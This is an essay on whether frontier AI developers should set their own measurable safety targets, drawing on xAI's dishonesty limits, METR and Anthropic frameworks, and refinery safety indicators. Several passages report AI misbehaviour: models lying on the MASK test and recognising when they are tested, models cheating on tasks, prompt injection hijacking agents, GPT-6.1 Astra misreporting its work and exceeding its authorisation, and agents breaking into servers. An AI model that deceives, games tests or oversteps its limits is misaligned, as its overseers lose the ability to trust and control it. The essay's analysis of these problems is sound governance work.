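# Should firms set their own measurable safety targets before shared industry standards exist?

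## The choice: own targets now, or a shared standard later

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do, have to judge whether each new model is safe enough to release. There is no agreed standard for how safe that is, and developers mostly work without numerical limits like those aviation regulators set on how often an aircraft may fail catastrophically. Should they set their own limits now, or wait for a standard that also binds their rivals? The question is open in AI governance, and firms in chemicals, oil refining, banking and card payments have faced versions of it.

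Suppose a developer has a new model ready for release. In tests, the model gave useful help to people trying to break into computer networks. The developer has built filters that stop most attempts to get this help, but not all. Two rivals will have comparable models on the market within weeks, and the developer can release now or spend another two months on the filters. To decide whether the filters are good enough, it can set its own target for the share of attempts they must block, rely on a general judgement, or wait and hope that someone else sets a target.

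In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It acknowledged that its requirements slow releases.

### Targets, thresholds and safeguards

A measurable safety target is a level of a measured result that a firm says it will meet. For example, a developer might promise that if skilled testers try 1,000 times to get help with breaking into a network, the released model will give usable help no more than five times. The indicator is the quantity the firm measures, here the share of attempts that succeed. It stands in for how much help real criminals get, which is what people care about.

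Much of what companies announce about safety commits them to a process or an input rather than a level of safety. A process requirement prescribes steps, such as testing every model for misuse before release. A company can meet that requirement and still release a model that failed every test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more demanding requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for reaching a goal). The documents would have to argue about risk from evidence, but developers would still be required to produce an argument, not to reach a stated level of safety. An input target fixes what the firm puts in, such as a tenth of its research budget for safety. An accountant can check the spending, but not whether it made anything safer. Both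 kinds of commitment are still useful where nobody can yet measure the result, because outsiders can at least hold a firm to a step or a budget.

Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. They include filters on what a model will answer, checks on who the customers are, and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

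Firms usually use a threshold to decide when they need stronger safeguards, but the term covers two different things. A capability threshold is a level of model ability. OpenAI's policy, for instance, places one at the point where a model could give a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of the harm itself, like aviation regulators' limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour. A capability threshold determines when a firm must act but not how much danger may remain afterward, so two developers could adopt the same one, respond with safeguards of very different strength, and both be within their policies.

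A developer that wants a risk threshold needs to estimate expected harm, which is simply the number of harmful attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. Suppose, using invented figures for all three, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious cyberattack, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds because of the model's help, and that each success does $100 million of damage. Expected harm is then 1,000 × 0.0001 × $100 million, or $10 million a year.

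Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises roughly this objection. The Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, argues that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but that AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failures that aviation regulators could draw on. It prefers capability thresholds as a compromise for now. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training are easy to measure, but the Forum considers them a first filter at best, since smaller models can also be dangerous. The Forum's reasons are good, even though one would expect an association of developers to find strict numerical limits impractical. It also concedes that risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions once risk can be estimated reliably.

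### How developers came to set their own thresholds

In 2023, METR, a research non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, proposed that developers publish policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what they do about the results. These policies are now commonly called safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, under which the developer applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, and stops if it cannot apply them.

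Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy archived by AGORA, requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and assess whether a model has breached them. If it cannot keep a model's risks below them, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company promised to publish a framework for doing this before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

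The commitments let each company set its own thresholds. Companies were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The only formal requirement was that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold did not have to be a number or match other companies' thresholds.

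The people involved saw the companies' own thresholds as a first step. At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UK government's press release announcing the companies' promises, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, included predictions about their effects. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

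METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework, and four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. More than half of the frameworks were new in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence backed by an advisory panel from some 30 countries. The frameworks had some effect. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

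Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that safety frameworks typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Two companies, xAI and Magic, do rely on figures, but these are scores on capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than the harm it may cause. Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds leave useful flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. That is a fair defence of a first draft, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

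### What a shared standard can compel

A shared standard is a requirement and a method of measurement that several firms follow, either voluntarily or by law. How much it constrains them depends heavily on who writes it.

A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards that any firm may adopt, but it cannot make firms adopt them. Pressure to adopt a standard comes from customers who write it into contracts or legislators who refer to it in a statute. An industry body can make compliance a condition of membership and punish members who fall short, but it has no power over companies that don't join. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

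Laws apply to every firm in a jurisdiction, but AI regulation so far has made developers' own safety thresholds more binding without replacing them with shared ones. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". A company that departs from its framework breaks the law, but it can comply easily if the framework it wrote is undemanding. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further in that signatories are expected to set measurable risk tiers, but they still define those tiers themselves.

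The same holds for the accord six companies have signed with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines the two sides set in December 2026: an external auditor for each company by the end of that month, and "minimum internal standards for internal controls" a month later. Going by that description, the standards will be internal even though the auditors are external.

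### Three options

The developer described at the start can set its own measurable targets now. A promise to meet them whatever its rivals do is a unilateral commitment. Protection then begins with the next release instead of after a negotiation, and the firm learns whether the targets are workable. But the firm also bears the burden alone, and it may have chosen the wrong thing to measure.

A firm can wait for a shared standard and still do a lot of safety work. It can test its models, build filters and publish what it finds, while declining to bind itself to a number until that number binds other firms too. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI argued that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for how rigorous safeguards must be, and that international standards would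 help with collective action problems, where each party does badly by acting alone. No single firm can supply these things. But waiting only helps if the standard arrives, and as late as 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still proposing a starting point for one.

Or a firm can publish a provisional target now and promise to replace it with the common one when that exists. The Seoul text contains a weak form of that promise, to "contribute to and take into account" emerging international standards. The "Paris call for AI safety and security" of late 2026 goes further. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies and six countries agreed to develop common technical standards and adhere to them. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and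 it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promise.

If firms converge on a shared standard, its target may be weaker than the one a careful firm had already chosen. This is less of a problem if the standard sets only a minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, and lets firms exceed it.

### What the choice turns on

Four considerations decide between these options: measurement, consistency, delay and competition.

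A safety target is only as reliable as its indicator, and AI developers' indicators are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently when tested. A developer can therefore meet its target and still release a dangerous model, while the result falsely reassures people. This objection, often raised against firms that set their own targets first, applies equally to a shared standard written early, which would have every company use the same faulty indicator.

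Two sound measurements can still be impossible to compare. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers using specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If every try has the same independent chance of success, that works out at a little under 7 per cent for a single try. One company could publish "50 per cent" and another "7 per cent" for models that are equally easy to fool, and neither would be lying. At the time of the Seoul summit, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for interoperable thresholds, which would prevent this kind of problem.

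Agreeing on a shared standard also takes time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Firms face much the same dilemma. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to move from the airlines' voluntary practices to federal regulation. He doubts that AI developers have as long, and adds that an industry can learn only from disasters small enough to survive.

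Wildeford describes competition among developers as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be better off if all kept strong safety practices, but a firm that drops its practices while the others keep theirs moves faster, spends less and may take their customers, so each is under pressure to drop them. A developer that delays a release by two months to meet its own target may lose ground, and the delay prevents little harm if a rival's equally dangerous model is already on sale. Some companies build this reasoning into their definition of acceptable risk by counting only marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. By that measure, a rival's careless release makes a firm's own model look safer.

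## How a firm builds a measurable target, and where the measurement fails

To set a measurable safety target, a developer has to name a harm, decide how much of it to tolerate, work out how a model could cause it, choose something to measure, pick the value that triggers action, and decide what that action is. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a target that a dangerous model would meet.

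xAI, which develops the Grok models, has left a useful public record of this. In 2025 it published two numerical limits that a model had to stay under before release. It then reported how several models scored, and by July 2026 it had dropped both limits. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, and METR have also written frameworks around test scores, but they use the scores for a different purpose.

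### Naming a harm and how much of it to tolerate

A firm first turns a general worry into a harm of a stated size. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) included the definition of catastrophic risk from California's Senate Bill 53. That definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage as one possible definition.

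Harms that fall outside the definition tend to get no target. Suppose a model helps criminals commit 10,000 frauds of $200,000 each. The damage totals $2 billion, but no single incident comes near California's threshold.

The developer then has to decide what chance of an incident that size it will tolerate, for example one in 10,000 per year. This number depends on how the firm weighs the benefits of a model against deaths the model might contribute to, most of them among people who never agreed to the risk, so no test can supply it. Developers rarely publish the number. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) commits to estimating the probability and severity of each harm, adding a safety margin and proceeding only if the risk is "acceptable", but it does not give a probability at which a risk stops being acceptable.

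A firm that skips this step can still set a limit for a test, but it has no particular reason to choose 5 per cent over 1 per cent, and it will be tempted to choose a limit that its current model already meets.

### Working out how the harm would happen

Next the developer asks what an attacker, or a malfunctioning model, would have to do to cause the harm. This step, called threat modelling, should produce a list of points where a safeguard could stop the attack, with something to measure at each. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with organisations including SecureBio, RAND and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to find the steps where a model's help would matter most. These steps include planning a weapon, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining the dangerous agent and doing the laboratory work. xAI's filters check conversations for these topics and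 block answers.

An attacker may take a route that nobody listed, and the list can go out of date quickly. In December 2025 xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests to protect against cyberattacks, because outside testers had found the models less able than a human professional. Six months later xAI wrote that frontier models could already give meaningful help with scouting targets, developing exploits and running attacks.

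xAI had no comparable account of how people might lose control of an AI system. It called the scenarios speculative and hard to specify, but it still set a numerical limit on dishonesty, on the grounds that a tendency to deceive raises the risk. That is plausible. However, nobody can work back from a tolerable chance of losing control to a tolerable rate of lying without some account of how one leads to the other.

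### What an indicator leaves out

xAI's indicator for dishonesty was the model's score on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), testers first put the model in a situation where lying would benefit it and record its answer. They then ask about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compare the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. The test therefore cannot count an answer as a lie if the model's beliefs shift from one neutral question to the next, however misleading the answer is.

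For misuse, xAI and SecureBio wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The indicator was the share of restricted questions the system answered. This measures the harm more directly, since it tests whether the safeguards withhold dangerous help, but its accuracy still depends on how closely the test questions resemble what a determined attacker would ask.

Developers also test what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. Grok 4 scored 60 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Human experts scored 22 per cent. xAI pointed out that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". That is fair, since building a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

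The score depends on the set-up. The web version of Grok 4 got 71 per cent on the same questions. xAI's later *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which compares Grok 4 with a successor, puts Grok 4 at 55 per cent, possibly because xAI had included questions with images. If a firm had set a capability threshold at 65 per cent, the same model could have scored above or below it.

Grok 4.20 also showed signs of recognising tests. In xAI's audit, the model's output mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of cases, and xAI warned that it could not rule out awareness that did not appear in the output.

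### Picking a trigger and a response

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy set a threshold of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. Magic promised that if a model scored higher at the end of training, the company would adopt a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities before developing the model much further or releasing it to the public. A lower score would show that a model was a mediocre programmer, which is decent evidence that it cannot automate AI research or run a complicated cyberattack, but weak evidence about dangerous capabilities in biology. Magic used this inexpensive test only to decide when to begin full testing, so it did not need to claim that a lower score proved safety.

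METR's template works the same way but has more tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming, laboratory biology, cyberattacks and AI research. METR leaves the cut-offs blank for each firm to fill in and lists other scores beside them for comparison. On BioLP-bench, for example, where a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, the average expert scored 38.4 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 33 per cent. Firms are supposed to pick cut-offs well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. Reaching the cut-off on any one test triggers fuller testing. METR describes simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

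If a firm filled in low cut-offs and its model stayed below all of them, that would be reasonable evidence that the model added little to catastrophic risk. But a careless firm could write 90 per cent in every blank and still claim to be safe. The template also requires that nobody has specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, which matters because a specialised model could do badly at mathematics and still be dangerous.

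The rule that one high score is enough matters. Grok 4 scored 47 per cent on BioLP-bench, well above the experts. Grok 4.1, released a few months later, scored 37 per cent, just below them, although it matched or beat Grok 4 on the other biology tests xAI reported. A firm that relied on BioLP-bench alone might have concluded that the newer model was safer.

The template also specifies how the firm responds when a model crosses a cut-off. The firm informs its chief executive and an outside auditor and starts the fuller tests. If these tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the firm applies the safeguards listed for that capability, or stops development and release until it can apply them. It must also halt frontier development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting the tests, that its security matches the model's capabilities.

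xAI used its numbers in another way. It called them its "risk acceptance criteria", so a score under the limit counted as grounds for release. A cheap test with a low cut-off makes a good alarm, because most of its errors only cause some unnecessary testing. As the final check before release it needs to be much better, since nothing comes after it to catch a mistake.

### xAI's limits and the scores that followed

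xAI's limits were an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries and a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK.

A limit of one in 20 is less strict than it may sound. If 200 people a year seriously sought help with a weapon and each asked one restricted question, a model close to the limit would answer about ten of them. Attackers also ask more than once. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

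xAI also did not specify whether the limit covered only ordinary requests or also jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a model's safeguards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published by AI Lab Watch, pointed out this omission. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter that screens incoming requests missed 3 per cent of direct requests for restricted biology, but 20 per cent when testers added a prompt injection, which is text meant to override the system's instructions. If the limit applied to the filter alone, Grok 4.1 would have met it on direct requests but exceeded it fourfold on those with a prompt injection. The model can also refuse requests that get past the filter, so the whole system probably did better, but xAI did not report a combined figure.

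The record on dishonesty is clearer. The table gives the rates for six models, including those in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1, two versions | November 2025 | MASK | 49% and 46% | Under 50% |
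| Grok 4.20, single-agent | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

A model that lied on 49 per cent of the questions met the target, so meeting it could not show that a model was honest, let alone that people could control it. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced lying in Grok 4.1, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4 had. If the 1,000 questions are like a random sample, chance alone can also move a score near 50 per cent by about three percentage points in either direction, so a score of 49 per cent cannot be distinguished from one over the limit.

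Grok Code Fast 1 missed the target by almost 22 points, and xAI released it anyway. The company said the result did not raise "serious concerns" because the model was for programming and it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. This might justify a separate limit for programming models, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that the framework, which xAI (2025) had published only six days before, exempted no particular uses from the limit. Programming also seems an odd use to exempt from a limit meant to guard against loss of control, because coding agents act on computers with less supervision than a chatbot.

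xAI then changed the test itself. For Grok 4.20, it used what it called a modified version of MASK. It gave no score for the model's multi-agent mode, which it also offered to users, because the test's instructions interfered with the instructions each agent needs. For Grok 4.5, it moved to MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, since speaking in an obvious role is not lying. But the reported rate fell from 27 per cent to 0.67 per cent when both the model and the scoring had changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from each.

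By then there was no limit to meet. xAI described Grok 4.5's dishonesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

xAI's results on a danger that neither limit covered went the other way. AgentDojo is a test of how often planted instructions can hijack a model that is using tools such as email. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Grok 4 and at most 5 per cent of the time against Grok 4.1, but 33 per cent of the time against Grok 4.20, which had xAI's best MASK score up to that point. Changes in how xAI ran the test may explain part of the increase. Even so, a reader who looked only at the two targets would have missed it entirely.

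### Results that settle nothing

Anthropic faced a harder measurement problem, because it wanted to know whether its models could really help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either.

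Easy tests are informative mainly while models fail them. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about a virus is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. Once a model can answer them, no written test can show whether a person with its help would succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

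The doubt was about what any score implied for the real world, so a more precise trigger value would not have helped. A firm can, however, decide in advance how it will act when in doubt. In May 2025, Anthropic chose caution and applied stronger safeguards without proof that a model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. This gave the public more protection, but it made the threshold less useful for persuading other companies and governments to act, as Anthropic had hoped reaching one would. Anthropic found that it could not make a strong case to them while it was uncertain itself.

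### Models that outgrow the test

METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon would make an attractive trigger for tighter controls, but METR calls its own estimates above 16 hours unreliable. If a developer promised to tighten its controls once a model could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, it could not reliably tell when a model had reached that point.

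METR's estimate for one model was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. The right way to count them is not obvious. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding a way to cheat can take some skill, and a developer should worry about a model that does it. If a firm had set a trigger at 40 hours, the model would have been well below it on the lowest estimate and well above it on the other two. The firm would need to set the counting rule along with the trigger, before it saw the result.

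Scores on biology tests also have little room left to rise. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Grok 4 scored 87 per cent in August 2025 and Grok 4.6 scored 90 per cent a year later. Grok 4.1, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 scored between 87 and 91 per cent. People tested on the same material scored 61 per cent. The score could stay flat while a firm's models became far more useful to an attacker in ways that a multiple-choice test does not cover.

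METR's template is a partial remedy. Under it, firms should forecast when a model will cross a cut-off, based on how test scores rise with the computing power used in training. Once a firm has started the fuller tests, it must repeat them at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one it tested. These rules give firms warning, but firms still have to build harder tests faster than models learn to pass them.

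### The injury rate at Texas City

A firm can measure something accurately and still be measuring the wrong thing. The oil industry learned this from an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which poured out of a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

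BP had judged the refinery's safety largely by its rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls, cuts and burns. In 2004 that rate was well below the industry average, although workers had died at the site that year. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, concluded in 2007 that the low injury rate had misled BP about the danger of fires and explosions. BP had better warnings of that danger, since flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight serious earlier incidents and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most of its previous start-ups. A panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it had these larger dangers under control.

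The two kinds of accident have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent injuries, but they don't fix a faulty level gauge. Explosions are also rare, so a refinery's record can look excellent for years while its equipment gets steadily worse.

The Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop shared indicators for this second kind of danger. The union withdrew before the work was finished, and the institute published the standard in 2010 as API Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of hazardous material, such as those that kill someone or exceed a set quantity within an hour, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tier 3 covers problems that triggered a safety system, and Tier 4 covers whether a site is keeping up with work such as inspections and training. Companies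 report the first two tiers publicly, using common definitions, so outsiders can compare one company with another. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a site's own use.

The lower tiers help because they include enough events to learn from. If a refinery has one Tier 1 release every five years on average, a year with none is almost no evidence that it is becoming safer. The same refinery might record dozens of Tier 3 events in that year, and a rise in that number would be a warning.

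An AI developer can make BP's mistake with refusal rates. Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's chat test, but its violation rate was 30 per cent on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with tools will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. A firm that judged its safety by the chat test would have had an excellent record. It would learn more by also counting near misses, roughly equivalent to Tier 3, such as cases where one safeguard failed and another caught the problem.

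### Do "zero accident" targets work?

Choosing a tolerable level of harm is difficult, so some firms set the target at zero. Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?*, compared serious and fatal accidents at large British construction firms with and without a zero-accident policy. They found that people working under a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to suffer a life-changing or fatal accident.

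This comparison does not show that zero targets cause accidents. The worst accidents are rare, so small differences may be due to chance, and firms with more dangerous projects may have been more likely to adopt the policy. Sherratt and Dainty also urged caution. But if zero targets sharply reduced the worst accidents, we would expect the comparison to show some sign of it.

Zwetsloot and colleagues (2017) were more favourable. They surveyed more than 8,800 managers and workers in seven European countries, at 27 companies that had adopted a "zero accident vision". They found strong commitment to safety among both managers and workers, which they regarded as a main driver of improvement. But the study had no comparison group of companies without the vision, and a survey of attitudes and practices cannot show whether serious accidents fell. Supporters also tend to describe zero as an ambition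 that guides a company's work rather than a target that managers have to hit each year.

A strict zero target is risky partly because it makes every reported accident a failure. Workers and managers then have a motive to keep quiet about small injuries and near misses, and the firm loses information that might have prevented a large accident.

### The incentive not to cross a threshold

AI developers have a similar motive to keep quiet. If a developer declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has to pay for stronger safeguards and may have to delay the release, whereas it can start selling the model if it declares the threshold uncrossed. The same firm usually designs the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and interprets the results.

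A firm can get the convenient answer without lying. If its testers spend a few days trying to get a model to do something dangerous and fail, they can honestly report that the model did not do it, even though a more patient criminal might succeed. METR's template therefore requires testers to try as hard as a malicious user with full access to the model might, including by giving the model extra training and any tools that would improve its chances. An internal committee and an outside organisation then make the final decision about which capabilities the firm can rule out.

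A firm can also avoid the burden of its own target by defining the required safeguards so that they are easy to meet. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have done this for its most capable future models, but said that doing so would have undermined the intent of its policy, and restructured the policy instead. Outsiders would have had a hard time objecting to easy requirements, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for those models largely undefined.

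A firm can reduce the temptation by promising to apply the stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks the dangerous ability. An inconclusive result then costs the firm money rather than putting the public at risk. But the firm still gains if the test is too weak to reveal the ability, so this works only if someone outside the firm judges whether the test was hard enough.

### Correcting a bad number

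Given these problems, a firm might prefer to drop numerical limits and rely on judgement, as xAI has now done. This approach has some merit. xAI says its final decision considers all the available evidence, including attacks by human experts and the reliability of each test, and a 50 per cent limit on MASK was a poor substitute for that.

Nobody outside a firm can check a result against a threshold the firm hasn't published. xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below its framework's safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but the framework doesn't give those thresholds as scores. Grok 4.6 got 67.4 per cent on the virology test, about three times the score of human experts, and readers can't tell how close that was to xAI's threshold. By contrast, the limit of 50 per cent that applied to Grok Code Fast 1 was badly chosen but published, so critics could hold xAI to it and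 point out that the model's 71.9 per cent was over the limit.

People can also correct a number when they know how it was measured. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier refusal scores covered only English prompts, although the test was meant to cover six languages. It published the multilingual results and warned readers not to compare them directly with the old ones. It also corrected several results in the Grok 4.6 card, including the MASK result, five days after releasing it. The American Petroleum Institute has also revised its refinery indicators since 2010. Nobody can correct a promise of acceptable risk this way, because it does not commit the firm to any particular measurement.

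This reply is persuasive as long as a firm does not use corrections to relax its targets without anyone noticing. METR's template offers some protection, because a committee has to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the firm keeps a public list of changes with links to the old versions. A firm that adopts a new scoring method could also score at least one model under both methods. If xAI had done this when it moved to MASK-Rectified, readers would know how much more honest Grok 4.5 was than Grok 4.20.

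## What a firm gains and risks by setting targets first

A competitor of xAI with no published limit could have released Grok Code Fast 1 without breaking a promise. So a firm needs a good reason to announce a target before anyone requires one. One reason is that a target changes how the firm's own staff work. Rivals may also copy the target, and legislators may build on it. But the firm may face fines and lawsuits if it misses the target, and its voluntary effort may weaken public demand for regulation.

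### Making safeguards a condition of launch

Safety work competes with product work for engineers and computing power. If a product can ship without a safeguard, the safeguard can easily slip to the next quarter. A promise not to ship without it gives the product team a reason to want it finished.

Anthropic designed its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to have this effect, and in February 2026 it published an assessment of the results. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. The rules for releasing a model under the third level, ASL-3, were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using it to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet them, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that filter users' requests and the model's answers. It reports that the policy pushed it to make these classifiers increasingly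 accurate, and that it has run the ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

A company's favourable review of its own policy is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their protections in 2025. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) lists tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring among the measures that they and Anthropic reported. Anthropic might therefore have built something like its classifiers without the policy, once its models became good at biology. But the other two companies had their own frameworks by then, so we can't infer from their actions what a developer with no policy would have done. The policy more plausibly affected timing, since Anthropic's engineers knew in outline what ASL-3 required about 20 months before they had to put it into effect.

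Anthropic specified its ASL-3 safeguards in detail and built them, but it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, which were largely undefined. One reading is that a target motivates engineers when it specifies what to build. But the higher levels were also much harder to meet, which might explain the outcome equally well. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

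Like most frameworks, Anthropic's policy set no numerical limit on harm. The company's record therefore supports deciding launch requirements in advance, but only indirectly supports expressing them as numbers.

A condition of launch also puts pressure on the people who decide whether it applies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises and is sharply critical of them. But Karnofsky is a credible source on this problem because he was describing his own work.

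### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users.

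It is unclear what standard the model had to meet, since Jain gave no score or pass mark in the reported remarks and the coverage mentions no published limit that the model missed. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the decision, did not name them. Jain also spoke of a trade-off, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the month, describes as a balance between the model's persistence in finishing tasks and its unauthorised behaviour. This sounds like a judgement based on a comparison with the previous model. A new model that is slightly more deceptive than the last one could pass or fail such a comparison, depending on how useful it is.

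So an unpublished standard was apparently enough to stop a valuable release, which counts against the claim that a firm needs a public target to restrain itself. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny in September 2026. In July, its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the attack, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the same month that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI would have found it hard to defend releasing a more deceptive model then. A published target would do more good in a quieter month, when a firm could release a slightly worse model without outsiders noticing.

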